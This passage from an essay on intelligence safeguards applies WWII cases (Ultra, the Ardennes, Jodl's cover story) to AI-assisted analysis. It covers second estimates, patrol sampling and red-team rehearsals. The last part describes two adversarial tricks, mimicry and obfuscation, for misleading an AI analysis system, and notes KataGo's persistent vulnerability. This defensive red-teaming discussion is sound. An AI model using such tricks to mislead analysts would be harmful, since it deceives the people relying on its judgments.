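Koch's practice at Third Army amounted to making a second estimate without the trusted source. After the October 1973 war, American agencies adopted a related method, devil's advocacy, which James Marchio discusses in an article in a CIA journal (2023). Software makes the second estimate easy, because a staff can run the same reports through the system again with one source removed. People then have to resolve the disagreements between the two estimates, and some of these will be false alarms. An estimate of the Colmar pocket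 without Ultra would have overstated the troops the Allies needed. If the same model writes both estimates, it may make the same mistake in each, so the staff needs a second model or a human analyst.

Patrols and reconnaissance flights can check a quiet sector directly. If one patrol had a 30 per cent chance of finding signs of a build-up, five independent patrols would have an 83 per cent chance of finding some. But patrols in the Ardennes were not independent, because the Germans kept most of their assault troops back from the front until the last nights and every patrol would have stopped short of them. Flights over the Eifel reached farther but depended on the weather. Patrols also risk lives, and captured men can tell the enemy which sector has attracted attention. Today a staff could send a drone, or have an analyst review a random sample of images in which the software found nothing,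 though such a review takes analysts away from the images it did flag.

The last safeguard is to rehearse deception. One team plays the enemy, studies how the system reaches its conclusions and tries to mislead it. *Analytic Abduction* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems can weigh explanations together, describes two tricks for such a team to try. In mimicry, the adversary makes the evidence fit someone else's known habits. In obfuscation, he makes it fit every explanation weakly, so that the defender keeps putting off a decision. Jodl's cover story was a form of mimicry, since it made Hitler's offensive look like the counter-attack Rundstedt would have planned. Officers who had to hide thirty divisions from their own intelligence staff in a rehearsal might have tried the same trick.

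Such exercises need people who understand the system well, and their results would be valuable to a real enemy. Defenders also learn only the tricks that the team thought of, and KataGo remained vulnerable even after its trainers had prepared it for a known attack. Too much practice could make officers see deception where there is none, as higher headquarters did when it decided that the activity Ross's engineers reported was a feint.
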